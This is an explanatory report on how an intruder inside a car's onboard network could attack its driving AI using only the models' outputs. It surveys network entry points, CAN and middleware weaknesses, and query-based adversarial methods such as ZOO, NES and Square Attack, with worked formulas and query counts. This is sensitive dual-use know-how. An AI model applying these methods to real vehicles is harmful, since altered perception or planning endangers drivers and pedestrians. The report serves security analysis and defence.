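# Black-box attacks on vehicle AI from inside the onboard computer system

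## What is a black-box attack on a vehicle's AI?

In a black-box attack on a vehicle's AI, an attacker tries to make one of the vehicle's learned models give a wrong output while knowing only the model's inputs and outputs, not how it works inside. The target may be the model that finds pedestrians in a camera image or the one that decides when to brake. Cars with an advanced driver assistance system (ADAS), which helps a human driver who remains responsible, already contain such models, and self-driving cars depend on them far more heavily.

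Many published attacks come from outside the vehicle, such as a sticker on a road sign or a fake sign projected from a drone. This report considers an attacker who has broken into the onboard ICT system, meaning the vehicle's computers, internal networks and outside connections. From there, the attacker may be able to change the data sent to a model and perhaps see how its output changes.

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

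Engineers usually describe automated driving as a pipeline in which sensors feed perception, perception feeds planning, and planning feeds control. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues) bases its account of the threats on that pipeline. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote the report with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and released it in February 2021.

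Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign. Its camera sends the software a frame, which is a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. If the car also has LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, a fusion step has to line up the two data streams.

Perception turns the numbers into objects. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score, such as "stop sign, 0.97". Most detectors in the 2021 literature were convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over the image to pick out edges and then shapes. Training on labelled pictures, not a programmer, sets the filters' values. Detectors in the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family find and label objects with a single network. A tracker then gives each object an identity, which it is meant to keep from frame to frame, and estimates where the object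 will go next. The result is a compact description of the scene that gives the position of each object, such as a sign or a cyclist, the speed of those that are moving, and the car's own position among them.

Planning works from that description. Route planning finds a way through the road map, which ordinary shortest-path algorithms do well without any learning. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre, for example to stop before the junction, wait until the path is clear and then turn left. Programmers can write the rules for this by hand, or a model can learn them by imitating human drivers or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and comes to favour those that earn a reward. Motion planning then converts the manoeuvre into a series of points for the car to drive through.

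Control carries out the trajectory. A typical controller compares the target speed or steering angle with the measured one, corrects for any difference, and measures again. A car has dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), and the controller sends its commands to them largely over the CAN bus, a long-established vehicle network for short messages, including those to the brakes and steering.

An AI component is any module in this chain that learned its behaviour from data. In 2021 these were mostly perception modules. Dede and colleagues described machine learning for planning and control as "still in its infancy", and learned motion planners as too immature for commercial cars. Three years later, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, described a broader role for AI, predominant in localisation, perception, planning and interaction with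 people, and somewhat smaller in control. They also described end-to-end deep learning as becoming the main approach to planning. Both accounts come largely from published research, and Dede and colleagues warn that manufacturers release little about what is actually in their cars. An attacker therefore starts with little information about a vehicle's AI.

End-to-end models merge stages of the pipeline. Some handle perception and planning jointly, while others turn camera pixels directly into a steering command. Developers merge stages because separate modules waste computation and because an uncertainty that arises early can grow as it passes from one module to the next. Merging probably both hinders and helps an attacker on the internal network. There may be no list of objects passing between computers to read or alter, but a wrong output from the model is already a driving decision.

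### Altered inputs and altered training data

Models that learn from data can give a wrong output when the input changes too slightly for a person to notice. In an example from Dede and colleagues, a standard image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a school bus with full confidence. Adding faint, carefully computed noise makes it label the same photograph as guacamole, with a confidence of 0.98. An input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example.

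The attacker's problem has a compact mathematical form, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, set out in their survey of the field. Let x be the clean input, y its correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker allows, and p sets how that change is measured. With p = ∞, ε limits the change to any single pixel, which gives a faint haze over the whole picture. With p = 0, it limits the number of pixels that change, and the result looks more like graffiti. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular wrong answer t, so the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. Fernández Llorca and colleagues rate targeted attacks as potentially more harmful in driving, but also harder to carry out and less likely to work on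 a model the attacker has never seen.

How does one find δ? The simplest classical recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇g(x)).

The function g measures how wrong the model is. Its gradient ∇g(x) gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the error, and the method moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times with smaller moves. All of these attacks need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attacker without the parameters has to find a useful direction from the model's outputs or from a surrogate model, a model the attacker owns and uses in place of the target. If an attack prepared on one model also works against another, researchers call this transfer.

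The budget ε has a different meaning inside a car. Research on adversarial examples developed around the idea that a human should not notice the change. No human watches a data link between two computers, so keeping the change small there mainly helps the attacker get past software that checks whether the data are plausible.

An evasion attack alters the input of a finished model, as when an attacker inside one car's network changes data while the car drives. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model itself comes out wrong. Dede and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone puts up signs that are shaped like stop signs but read SHOP. Self-driving cars stop at them and send some of these encounters to the manufacturer, where an employee marks them as false alarms to teach the model not to stop. Once the fleet has received the update, the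 attacker can make cars ignore a real STOP sign by using a sticker to turn the T into an H. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise accurate model fail. Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on vehicles.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can reach

"Black-box" describes how much the attacker knows about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters and sometimes its training data. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of it, such as the training set or the family of models it belongs to.

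That last definition, from Dede and colleagues, covers two different situations. The attacker may have a limited set of input-output pairs, or may be able to submit inputs and collect the outputs. Passive monitoring is recording a model's outputs on ordinary inputs that the attacker did not choose. A query is an input that the attacker chooses and gives to the model to see its output. The difference matters in practice because most known methods that work from outputs alone depend on many queries.

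The definition also assumes that the model returns its outputs to the attacker, as online services do. Yan and Yin explain black-box attacks through such services, which keep the model secret but answer every customer with either a list of confidence scores or only a label. A car offers no such service, so an attacker must first find out where in the vehicle a detector's outputs travel and whether they leave the chip at all.

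Attacks also differ in the access they require. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) classify them this way in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, another JRC report. External attacks act on the car from outside, by blinding a sensor, faking a radio message, or placing an object or a sticker where the camera will pick it up. Internal attacks first gain access by cable or radio, then target the in-vehicle networks or the ECUs. They call the consequences of internal access "completely catastrophic", since someone on the network can tamper with any internal message. However, that judgement covers the whole vehicle, and much of it does not concern AI.

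An attacker's knowledge of the model and access to the vehicle vary independently. A researcher who designs a sticker to fool a home-made sign detector has full knowledge of the model but no access to any car. In 2019 work summarised by Dede and colleagues, engineers at Harman International printed altered speed-limit signs that a commercial car misread as it drove round a test track. They also worked from outside the car, and they had not built its model. A rogue employee of the manufacturer might have both knowledge of the model and access to the onboard network. This report covers attackers who know little about the model but have deep access to the onboard system.

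A black-box attacker inside the onboard computer system can be powerful despite not knowing the model. The attacker may hold a man-in-the-middle position, a place on a data link where one can read messages and change them in transit. Changes in light, viewing angle and motion blur can degrade a finely tuned pattern on a sticker, but an attacker who writes directly into the data stream sets the exact numbers and avoids most of that loss. Not knowing the model is still a handicap, because exact control over the input is of limited use without knowing which change will work.

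Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider it likely that AI components in vehicles will be "proprietary and thus black-box for an attacker", unless someone leaks or steals the design. Although they had found no report of a model stolen from an actual vehicle, they cite a study in which researchers stole AI models by observing the data flow on an internal hardware connection of a kind that automated vehicles also contain. An intruder may therefore start with a black box and use access to the onboard system to learn how the model works. A threat analysis that treats the attacker's knowledge as fixed will miss this possibility.

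### The man-in-the-middle scenario

Dede and colleagues illustrate the threats with five hypothetical scenarios and rate each for impact, ease of detection and "cascade effect", the risk that the attack spreads to many vehicles. They consider cars that drive themselves under some or all conditions, without needing a driver ready to take over.

| Scenario | Impact | Detection | Cascade effect |
|---|---|---|---|
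| Altered road signs or markings | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low |
| Man-in-the-middle attack on the planning module | High | Difficult | High |
| Poisoning of stop-sign detection | High | Easy to difficult | Medium |
| Rogue firmware sent from the manufacturer's servers | High to crucial | Medium | High |
| Jamming of sensors and faking of satellite positioning | High to crucial | Medium | High |

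The man-in-the-middle scenario comes closest to the attacker described above. It runs as follows.

1. The attacker finds a flaw in the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, and exploits it over the internet.
2. From the head unit the attacker moves sideways through the car's computers until the in-vehicle network is within reach. Dede and colleagues mention a shortcut: someone with hands on the car during maintenance could plug in a tampered module, if the network does not authenticate its parts.
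3. The attacker takes up a man-in-the-middle position between perception and planning, and makes small changes to the description of the scene that the planner receives. The changes have to stay small to escape detection.
4. An adversarial attack on the planner's reinforcement learning model determines which small changes to make, so that the planner chooses the wrong behaviour. The car might accelerate at a stop sign, or turn although an obstacle lies in its path.

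Impact is rated high because the planner's choices reach the actuators and could cause an unsafe manoeuvre such as sudden braking. Detection is rated difficult because the tampering happens inside the network, where the attacker has fine control over the AI's inputs and a human operator is unlikely to notice. This does not settle how well an automatic monitor on the same network would detect it. The cascade rating is high only because an attacker who can exploit the head unit over the internet can automate the exploit and repeat it across a fleet. If the attacker got in through maintenance instead, the attack on the AI would be the same but would spread far less. All these ratings are expert judgements about invented cases, and they do not come from the rating procedure that vehicle cybersecurity engineers use.

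The scenario has two limitations. First, its target is a learned planner, which Dede and colleagues considered unready for commercial cars in 2021. The growth of end-to-end planning since then has made the scenario more relevant, although a fully merged model would have no separate scene description to alter. Second, the attacker "analyses the AI model used" before launching the attack, but Dede and colleagues do not specify how, or how much the attacker learns. An attacker who can study the model is at least partly outside the black-box setting.

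Hamon (2021) retold the report's scenario at a webinar that April, in slides that share the report's title, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, but moved the attack one stage earlier in the pipeline. In the slides, the attacker alters data on the way from the camera to the recognition system, so the car misses danger signs, and planning and control continue as if there were no danger. This attacker changes pixels, of which there are millions per frame, and targets the type of model that production cars actually contain. In the report, the attacker changes a far shorter list of positions and speeds. The two attacks require different access and methods, so evidence for one does not automatically apply to the other.

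### More than a hundred signs where there were two

Dede and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They trained YOLOv5, a freely available detector, on a public collection of German traffic scenes and checked that it performed well on new images. Then they attacked it in two ways.

In the "overflow" attack, an intruder has installed malicious software on the car's internal computer and can change the numbers that enter the detector. The intruder tries to flood the system with detections while keeping the image almost unchanged to the eye. In the published example, the detector finds both signs in the clean image. In the altered image, it reports more than 100 with high confidence, scattered over the whole frame. So many detections could slow the driving system if the software handles them badly, or lead the car to ignore the real signs.

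The other attack imitated a sticker by changing only a few pixels on the sign itself. The detector still located the sign correctly but classified "keep right" as "priority road".

The overflow result fairly demonstrates that someone with write access to such a detector's input can ruin its output with a change that is hard to see. The experiment does not measure what an attacker who could see only the model's outputs could do, because the experimenters had trained the model themselves and could inspect every parameter. The test also included no vehicle, no tracker to check whether a hundred new signs had appeared in earlier frames, and no planner to react to them, so the effects on driving are conjecture.

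Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade this kind of evidence on a scale. At level I, researchers have shown a vulnerability in a type of algorithm that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At level II the task is a driving task, at level III the demonstration includes a vehicle or a similar testbed, and at level IV the vulnerability has affected a vehicle on the road. The overflow experiment belongs at level II. So do most of the evasion attacks in their selection, including the only one aimed at a planner, in which false motion feedback led to a wrong trajectory. The level IV entries are real incidents that they judge were probably accidents with no attacker involved.

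### Who says that outputs are enough?

Dede and colleagues define black-box attacks in one section of their chapter and describe an intruder on the in-vehicle network in another. They do not claim that an intruder in a vehicle's ICT system can defeat its AI using only the models' outputs, although that claim is sometimes attributed to their work. They write that researchers have demonstrated black-box attacks in general in many contexts, usually with the help of substitute models. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the attacker to face a black box, which limits the attacker and does not imply that the attack will succeed.

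The closest wording is on a single slide by Hamon about real-world cases, which describes the work of Tencent's Keen Security Lab on a Tesla in 2019. According to the slide, the researchers tested hacking the car remotely and attacking its autopilot "only with access to the outputs of various neural network models", for example by attacking lane detection to turn the car into the oncoming lane. This is one JRC author's one-line summary of another group's experiment, and it is hard to reconcile with the report that Hamon co-wrote. That report describes the Tencent project as a comprehensive study in reverse engineering, which would normally reveal much more than outputs. It also attributes the fake lane to stickers on the road, an effect it describes as not yet demonstrated in real driving conditions.

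## How can an attacker enter the onboard system, and what is visible from inside?

What an intruder can learn about a vehicle's AI depends on which onboard computer they control. A car has several internal networks, and much of their traffic is unrelated to AI components. An intruder who controls the dashboard screen may see no more of the pedestrian detector's output than the driver does.

### The computers and the links between them

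*Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, describes a generic automated vehicle for PRISSMA, a French research project on the safety and security of automated transport. The vehicle has separate subsystems for the cabin, the powertrain and the chassis, which includes steering and brakes. It also has an automated driving system, sensors, a satellite positioning receiver and a radio station for contact with other vehicles and the roadside. An internal network connects these parts.

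In a production car, two computers handle most of the outside connections. The head unit runs the dashboard screen, navigation and music, and pairs with phones over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The telematics unit has its own SIM card and handles jobs such as emergency calls and remote unlocking. The driving computer runs the AI components. In a car with simple driver-assistance (ADAS) functions, it may be a small processor in the camera housing behind the windscreen, while a more automated car has a larger computer that takes input from several cameras. A gateway between the car's networks passes selected messages from one to another.

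An ECU on a CAN bus sends each message over a shared pair of wires to every other ECU on that bus. The message carries a number that identifies its content, not its receiver. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences, traces many of the bus's weaknesses to this shared design. An intruder who controls one ECU can read everything on its bus and send messages under a number that belongs to another ECU.

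On a shared bus, however, an attacker does not sit between sender and receiver. To change another ECU's message in transit, rather than send a competing one, the attacker must control a gateway or have unusually deep control of the hardware that connects an ECU to the wires. Serag and colleagues cite research that achieved this hardware control remotely, through software, on many ordinary ECUs.

Camera images are too large to send over CAN. A classic CAN message holds up to eight bytes, while one uncompressed colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 6.2 million bytes, or nearly 780,000 messages. Many cameras therefore send video straight to the driving computer over a dedicated cable. Others use Automotive Ethernet, usually through switches that forward each packet only towards its destination, so an intruder on one branch of the network does not automatically see the traffic on another.

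A slower variant of Automotive Ethernet, 10BASE-T1S, instead connects several computers to one shared cable, and Serag and colleagues judge that eavesdropping and impersonation probably work on it as they do on CAN. They expect shared buses to remain the norm because wiring is expensive and heavy. A car's cable harness is its third-heaviest component, after the engine and chassis. Switched and dedicated links would then appear only where a function needs them, and cameras are a likely candidate.

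The boundaries inside a car are also changing. Older designs give infotainment, chassis and powertrain separate networks. The newer zonal design saves cable by connecting each device to the nearest computer, whatever the device's function. *CANsec*, a white paper from the chip-design vendor CAST, describes this as breaking through the old separation between functions. Functions are also being combined on the chips themselves. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025) examines 180 reported flaws in the software of automotive chips that combine processors, communication interfaces and AI accelerators. If a manufacturer runs the dashboard and the driver assistance on one such chip, only software separates them.

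### What the gateway does and does not separate

A gateway works mainly as a filter. It might pass the car's speed to the head unit, so that the music gets louder on the motorway, but block a braking command sent the other way. gHale (2026) explains in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* that without such a barrier, anyone on the car's Wi-Fi network could reach its other systems.

The gateway's filter does not check messages between two ECUs on the same bus or data on a camera cable that runs directly to the driving computer, because neither passes through the gateway. The direct connection protects the camera link from an intruder in the head unit, but it also prevents the gateway from detecting tampering on the cable.

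A filter also does not normally check whether a permitted message is true. Serag and colleagues give the example of a compromised brake ECU that reports false brake values under its own number. The messages arrive on time and in the right format, and they could even carry valid authentication. Detecting the false values would require comparing them with the behaviour of the rest of the vehicle. A planner that relies on them would work from false data even though the messages broke no network rules.

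A driving computer needs some traffic from outside, such as map data and software updates, and it has to send requests to the brakes and steering, so the gateway must leave those routes open. For a threat analysis, a list of which messages may enter the driving computer, and which ECUs may send them, is therefore more informative than a network diagram showing that a gateway is present.

### Remote flaws: from the head unit to the steering

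In the best-known remote break-in, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached a Jeep Cherokee's infotainment system over the mobile network and interfered with driving functions, and Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). According to gHale, they could control the steering, brakes and accelerator.

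After entering the head unit in that attack, the researchers still could not send driving commands from its main processor. A second chip in the unit connected the processor to the CAN bus, the network that carries those commands, and the researchers had to replace that chip's software before they could send their own messages. They did not need to look for a camera stream or a learned model, so the attack provides little evidence of how hard either would have been to reach.

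Ten years later, researchers from the security firm PCAutomotive demonstrated a similar route into a 2020 Nissan Leaf. At Black Hat Asia in April 2025, they described entering the head unit over Bluetooth and then keeping a connection to it over the mobile network. They could take screenshots of the infotainment display, record conversations in the cabin, operate the doors and wipers, and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. Again, they controlled body and steering functions but not the driver-assistance camera. The screenshots matter for a black-box attack because in some cars the same screen shows what the driver-assistance system has recognised.

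### Phone apps and manufacturers' servers

When an owner unlocks a car by phone, the app usually logs in to an account on the manufacturer's servers, which send the command to the SIM card in the car's telematics unit. The security researcher Sam Curry described this arrangement to ReversingLabs, a software security company, after he and his colleagues probed several carmakers' systems and found them easy to tamper with.

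In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah published an account of a flaw in a website for Subaru employees that could have let them locate, unlock and start customers' cars. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of being told about it. An attacker could have used the service's existing commands on a very large number of cars, but none of those commands could read or change a camera image.

A server flaw can expose vehicle data without giving an attacker access to any car. In December 2024 it emerged that data from around 800,000 electric Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda cars had been exposed on the internet for months. The records contained precise locations and owners' contact details, gHale reports. An ethical hacker group found the leak after a tip from a whistleblower, and it was closed before criminals used it.

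Flaws in apps, websites and cloud services make up a growing share of reported automotive software vulnerabilities. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology classified 413 vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and September 2024, and found that this share had nearly tripled since the previous decade (*Software Quality Journal*, September 2026). McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, puts the new share at more than a third, which implies that it was once about one in eight. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), an earlier count covering 2018 to 2024, also shows a shift from embedded software towards external applications.

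*Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that these shares of reported flaws depend on what researchers look for and what companies disclose, and do not measure a driver's chance of being attacked. About 45% of the 413 flaws were rated high severity, but the ratings do not show whether a flaw lets an attacker reach an AI component.

A cloud flaw would let most attackers on a vehicle's AI reach many cars, but they would still have the harder work to do. Two kinds of server are exceptions. Through a server that distributes software updates, an attacker could replace the model outright. The other kind of server collects driving recordings for training. If those recordings include the detector's outputs alongside the camera images, someone who steals them gets the results of passive monitoring without entering a car's onboard system.

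### Workshops and suppliers

A mechanic has legitimate access that a remote attacker would first have to obtain. In the PRISSMA analysis, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues assign workshop staff the right to configure the vehicle's software, update it and review its logs. A remote maintenance administrator can also change how the communication unit connects to the internal network and sensors, and can modify the audit logs. An attacker who takes over that account could remove some evidence of an intrusion.

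The usual physical entry point is the diagnostic port, a standard socket in the cabin. The diagnostic protocol includes privileged operations, such as reading or rewriting an ECU's memory, which manufacturers can protect with a form of password exchange. Serag and colleagues note that an attacker with brief access to the vehicle can leave a small device on the network, possibly with its own wireless connection. Researchers have also taken over wireless adapters that drivers plug into the port, which lets an attacker enter remotely.

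Workshops may not guard this access well. In the University of Skövde's *Major gaps in cybersecurity at auto workshops* (2024), a summary of a Swedish study, the security researcher Marcus Nohlberg warns that much of the vehicle fleet could be open to attack "or already breached". The study examined what workshops know about security and did not document a break-in, so the suggestion that vehicles have already been breached is speculation.

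Workshop access could expose more of the AI than any of the remote cases above. An attacker using a diagnostic tool with permission to read the driving computer's memory might be able to copy the model, and would then have white-box access to it. Whether this works depends on how the manufacturer has encrypted the software and restricted the tool.

Suppliers create a different exposure because many manufacturers use the same parts. *16 CVEs Reveal Hidden Risks in Automotive Open‑Source Components*, from Black & White Path, reports that sixteen flaws became public on 1 May 2026 in small open-source components that handle CAN messages, vehicle diagnostics and truck networks. The Gothenburg team scanned 20 automotive software repositories and identified 827 vulnerable libraries. Nordqvist cautions that a vulnerable library in a repository does not prove that any given car contains an exploitable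 version. An attacker might use these weak points, but neither count includes a confirmed break-in.

### Seven flaws in the next version of CAN

Once inside, an intruder has to move through the internal network, and newer networks do not necessarily make this harder. *A Formal Security Analysis of CAN XL*, which Zhaozhou Tang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August, examined the latest version of CAN and found that its core rules for sending messages and handling errors keep every known weakness of the older versions. Georgia Tech's later announcement, *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026), also reported seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL.

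An attacker who controls one computer on a CAN XL network could intercept and replace messages, take another computer offline, or send different information to different computers. The last is a particular concern for automated driving because a planner and the safety monitor that checks it could receive different accounts of the same situation.

Tang and colleagues confirmed all seven flaws on commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a physical test network built to resemble a vehicle's. Several attacks were faster and harder to detect than their counterparts on classic CAN. One manufacturer has released a fix for its device, but the flaws are in the standard, so they affect any product that follows it.

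The study assumes the attacker is already inside the onboard system and does not show how to get in. Georgia Tech also warns that the flaws could let attackers take control of driver-assistance functions. This warning extends results from a test network to future cars, as few production vehicles use CAN XL yet. The paper supports a prediction from an earlier review by Serag and colleagues, but the support is not independent because several researchers worked on both.

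CAN XL probably matters more for data about objects than for images. Its messages can hold up to 2,048 bytes, and its bit rate can reach 20 megabits per second or more, according to *CAN XL (extended data-field length)* by CAN in Automation, the industry group for CAN. At 20 megabits per second, the uncompressed camera frame from the earlier example would take about two and a half seconds to send, but a list of fifty objects with their positions and speeds fits into one or two messages. If CAN XL becomes the main network for driver assistance, as the Georgia Tech researchers expect, such lists may well travel over a shared bus, where any compromised ECU can read them.

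### Named channels inside the driving computer

Much of the data that would help someone attack the AI never leaves the driving computer. The detector, tracker and planner often run there as separate programs and exchange data through publish-subscribe middleware. Each program publishes its results on a named channel, and any program that needs them subscribes to that channel. For example, the camera program might publish on "front image". The detector subscribes to that channel and publishes its results on "objects", which the planner subscribes to.

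The sender does not need a list of the programs that receive its messages. Developers can therefore easily add or replace modules, but an unwanted program can also join unnoticed if the middleware does not check permissions. One compromised program can then subscribe to "objects" and record every detection. It can also publish false objects on the same channel, and the planner may be unable to distinguish them from the detector's own.

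Even when permissions are checked for each channel, a program can get more access than it needs, because one message usually contains many fields. For example, a logging program that needs only the time stamp from each message on the "objects" channel can also read every label, position and score. Similarly, a program that has to correct one field in a message and publish the result can also alter the other fields.

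David Ke Hong and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 in Apollo, the open-source self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their tool, AVGuardian, analysed the program code to find which message fields each module uses, and compared these with the fields the module could read or write. It found 581 cases of excess permission. The researchers built several attacks that exploited such permissions, including some that could lead to a collision, and Baidu confirmed the problems.

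AVGuardian shows what one compromised module can do to the others, but an attacker must first compromise that module, possibly through flawed third-party code. A flaw in an image-decoding library, for example, could give an attacker the permissions of whichever module uses it. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes scans of the main open-source self-driving projects for programming weaknesses and third-party components with known flaws. Proprietary systems may have stricter rules than Apollo had in 2020, but outsiders can rarely check.

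### Four positions and what they reveal

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) counts the interfaces between perception and planning as part of the vision system that engineers must protect, and lists man-in-the-middle attacks among eight ways to attack it. How useful a man-in-the-middle position is to a black-box attacker depends on whether the attacker can change the model's input and whether they can see the resulting output.

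Few positions in the onboard system let an attacker both change a model's input and read its output. An attacker on the camera link can change the detector's input but cannot see its output. The channel that carries the detector's results lets an attacker read the output in detail, but changes made there affect the planner's input, not the detector's. To query the detector, an attacker needs write access to the camera link and read access to the results channel, or control of the driving computer itself.

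An attacker with access only to the camera link and a CAN bus would have to infer the detector's output from the vehicle's motion. Speed, steering angle and braking are often readable on the bus, but they are an unreliable guide to that output. A car may brake for a pedestrian, for a shadow the detector mistook for a pedestrian, or because the driver pressed the pedal. If an altered image lowers the detector's confidence from 0.97 to 0.80, the car may not react, and the attacker cannot tell that the change helped.

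The table assumes that the attacker holds only the position named in each row. The details vary between vehicles.

| Position | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | How much of the AI's output is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor link, between camera and driving computer | The images that go into the detector | Individual pixels or whole frames, if the attacker can rewrite them in time | None directly; only vehicle motion, if the attacker can also observe the car or read its CAN bus |
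| Perception output, between detector or tracker and planner | Object lists with labels, positions and speeds | The objects that the planner receives: add, remove, move or relabel them | The most detail: full object lists, with confidence scores if the software passes them on |
| Planner output, between planner and vehicle control | The planned path, or the requested speed and steering | The path or the requests themselves | The chosen manoeuvre, without the labels or scores behind it |
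| Driver display | Warnings, recognised speed limits and, in some cars, icons for nearby road users | What the driver sees, but normally nothing that the AI uses | A few labels or a simplified object list, usually without scores and with some delay |

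## How can outputs alone guide an attack?

With enough queries, an attacker who can change a model's input and read its output can find harmful changes by trial and error, without knowing how the model works internally.

### Measuring slopes with small probes

Imagine a detector with only two input values, a and b. Its score for an object is

score = 0.5 + 2a − 3b,

and it reports the object when the score is above 0.3. The attacker does not know this formula but can set a and b and read the score. At a = b = 0 the score is 0.5, so the detector reports the object.

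The attacker raises a by 0.01 and reads a score of 0.52, then lowers it by 0.01 and reads 0.48. The score changes by 0.04 over a distance of 0.02, so the slope is 2. The same two probes on b return 0.47 and 0.53, a slope of −3. The attacker must therefore decrease a and increase b to lower the score. Moving each by 0.05 gives 0.5 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.25, and the object disappears.

For an image x with many values, the same estimate for value number i is

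slopeᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

L is the score, or any other measure of success that the attacker can compute from the outputs. The probe size is h, and eᵢ is a change to value i alone. Together the slopes approximate the gradient, so the attack can proceed as a white-box attack would, for example with the fast gradient sign method. In the toy example the slopes are exact and the same everywhere. In a real network they change with the input, so the attacker has to measure them again after every step.

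Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this two-sided difference to attack image classifiers through their confidence scores. ZOO stands for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimising with a function's values but not its gradient. They note that the slopes need not be accurate, since the fast gradient sign method uses only their signs. They also use the logarithm of the scores, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the confidence, and small shifts among the others would otherwise be barely noticeable.

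### 301,056 queries for one estimate

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At two queries per value, one full estimate takes 301,056 queries. If the attacker sends the altered images over a camera link at 30 frames a second, this takes about 2.8 hours, and each step of the attack needs a new estimate.

The network in the ZOO experiments took larger images, so each full estimate would have needed 536,406 queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore update small batches of randomly chosen values without waiting for a full estimate. They also search for a noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to fit the image, which cuts the number of unknown values from 268,203 to 3,072. If the coarse noise is not enough, they move to a finer grid and concentrate on the regions that have changed most so far.

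Another way to save queries is to probe all the pixels at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, adapted a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES) for this purpose. The attacker draws a random noise pattern u that covers the whole image, queries the model once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted, and repeats this for n patterns:

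estimate = (1/n) · Σ [(L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)) / 2h] · uᵢ.

The term in square brackets is the slope of L along pattern uᵢ. A pattern that raises the score a lot gets a large positive weight in the average, one that lowers it gets a negative weight, and one with no effect gets zero weight.

The toy detector shows why this works. Raising a and b together by 0.01 gives a score of 0.49, and lowering both gives 0.51, so the slope along (1, 1) is −1 and the contribution is (−1, −1). Along (1, −1), the two scores are 0.55 and 0.45, so the slope is 5 and the contribution is (5, −5). The average of the two contributions is (2, −3), the true pair of slopes. If the attacker had stopped after the first pattern, the estimate would have had the wrong sign for a, but using it to raise both values by 0.05 would still have lowered the score to 0.45. An estimate from a few random patterns is rough but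 often good enough to make progress.

At 30 frames a second, a step that uses 50 pairs of queries (100 in all) takes 3.3 seconds, far less than 2.8 hours. Thirty such steps still take 100 seconds, though, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 km, leaving the scene the attacker was working on far behind.

Thirty steps is only an example, and a harder goal can take many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a standard network, Inception v3, give a randomly chosen wrong label to each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. They changed each pixel value by at most 5% of its range. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

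### Keeping whatever lowers the score

An attacker can also use random search, which doesn't require estimating slopes. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the score moves the right way, and discards it otherwise. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can take surprisingly few queries if the changes are chosen well.

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colours up or down by the full budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts its colours to the limit, and queries the model. It keeps the square if the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong label's score has shrunk. It repeats these steps with gradually smaller squares until the model gives a wrong label.

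Changing square blocks of pixels works well against convolutional networks because a solid block can change the output of one of their small filters much more than the same number of scattered pixels can. On the network ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries when it changed squares and 401 when it changed scattered pixels independently.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that successful attacks on three ImageNet networks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network, with a failure rate of at most 0.3%. On one network the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone were usually enough. These attacks succeed if the network gives any wrong label, which may be enough for someone who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised, but not for someone who needs the car to read a particular speed limit.

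### When only the label is visible

Yan and Yin call an attack score-based if the model returns confidence scores and decision-based if it returns only a category. In a car, the driver display is a likely source of category-only outputs.

Without the scores, an attacker learns much less from each probe. In the toy example, all four probes around a = b = 0 leave the score between 0.47 and 0.53, so each returns the same label, "object reported". The label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, which here is the set of inputs where the score is exactly 0.3, so the attacker has to find that boundary first.

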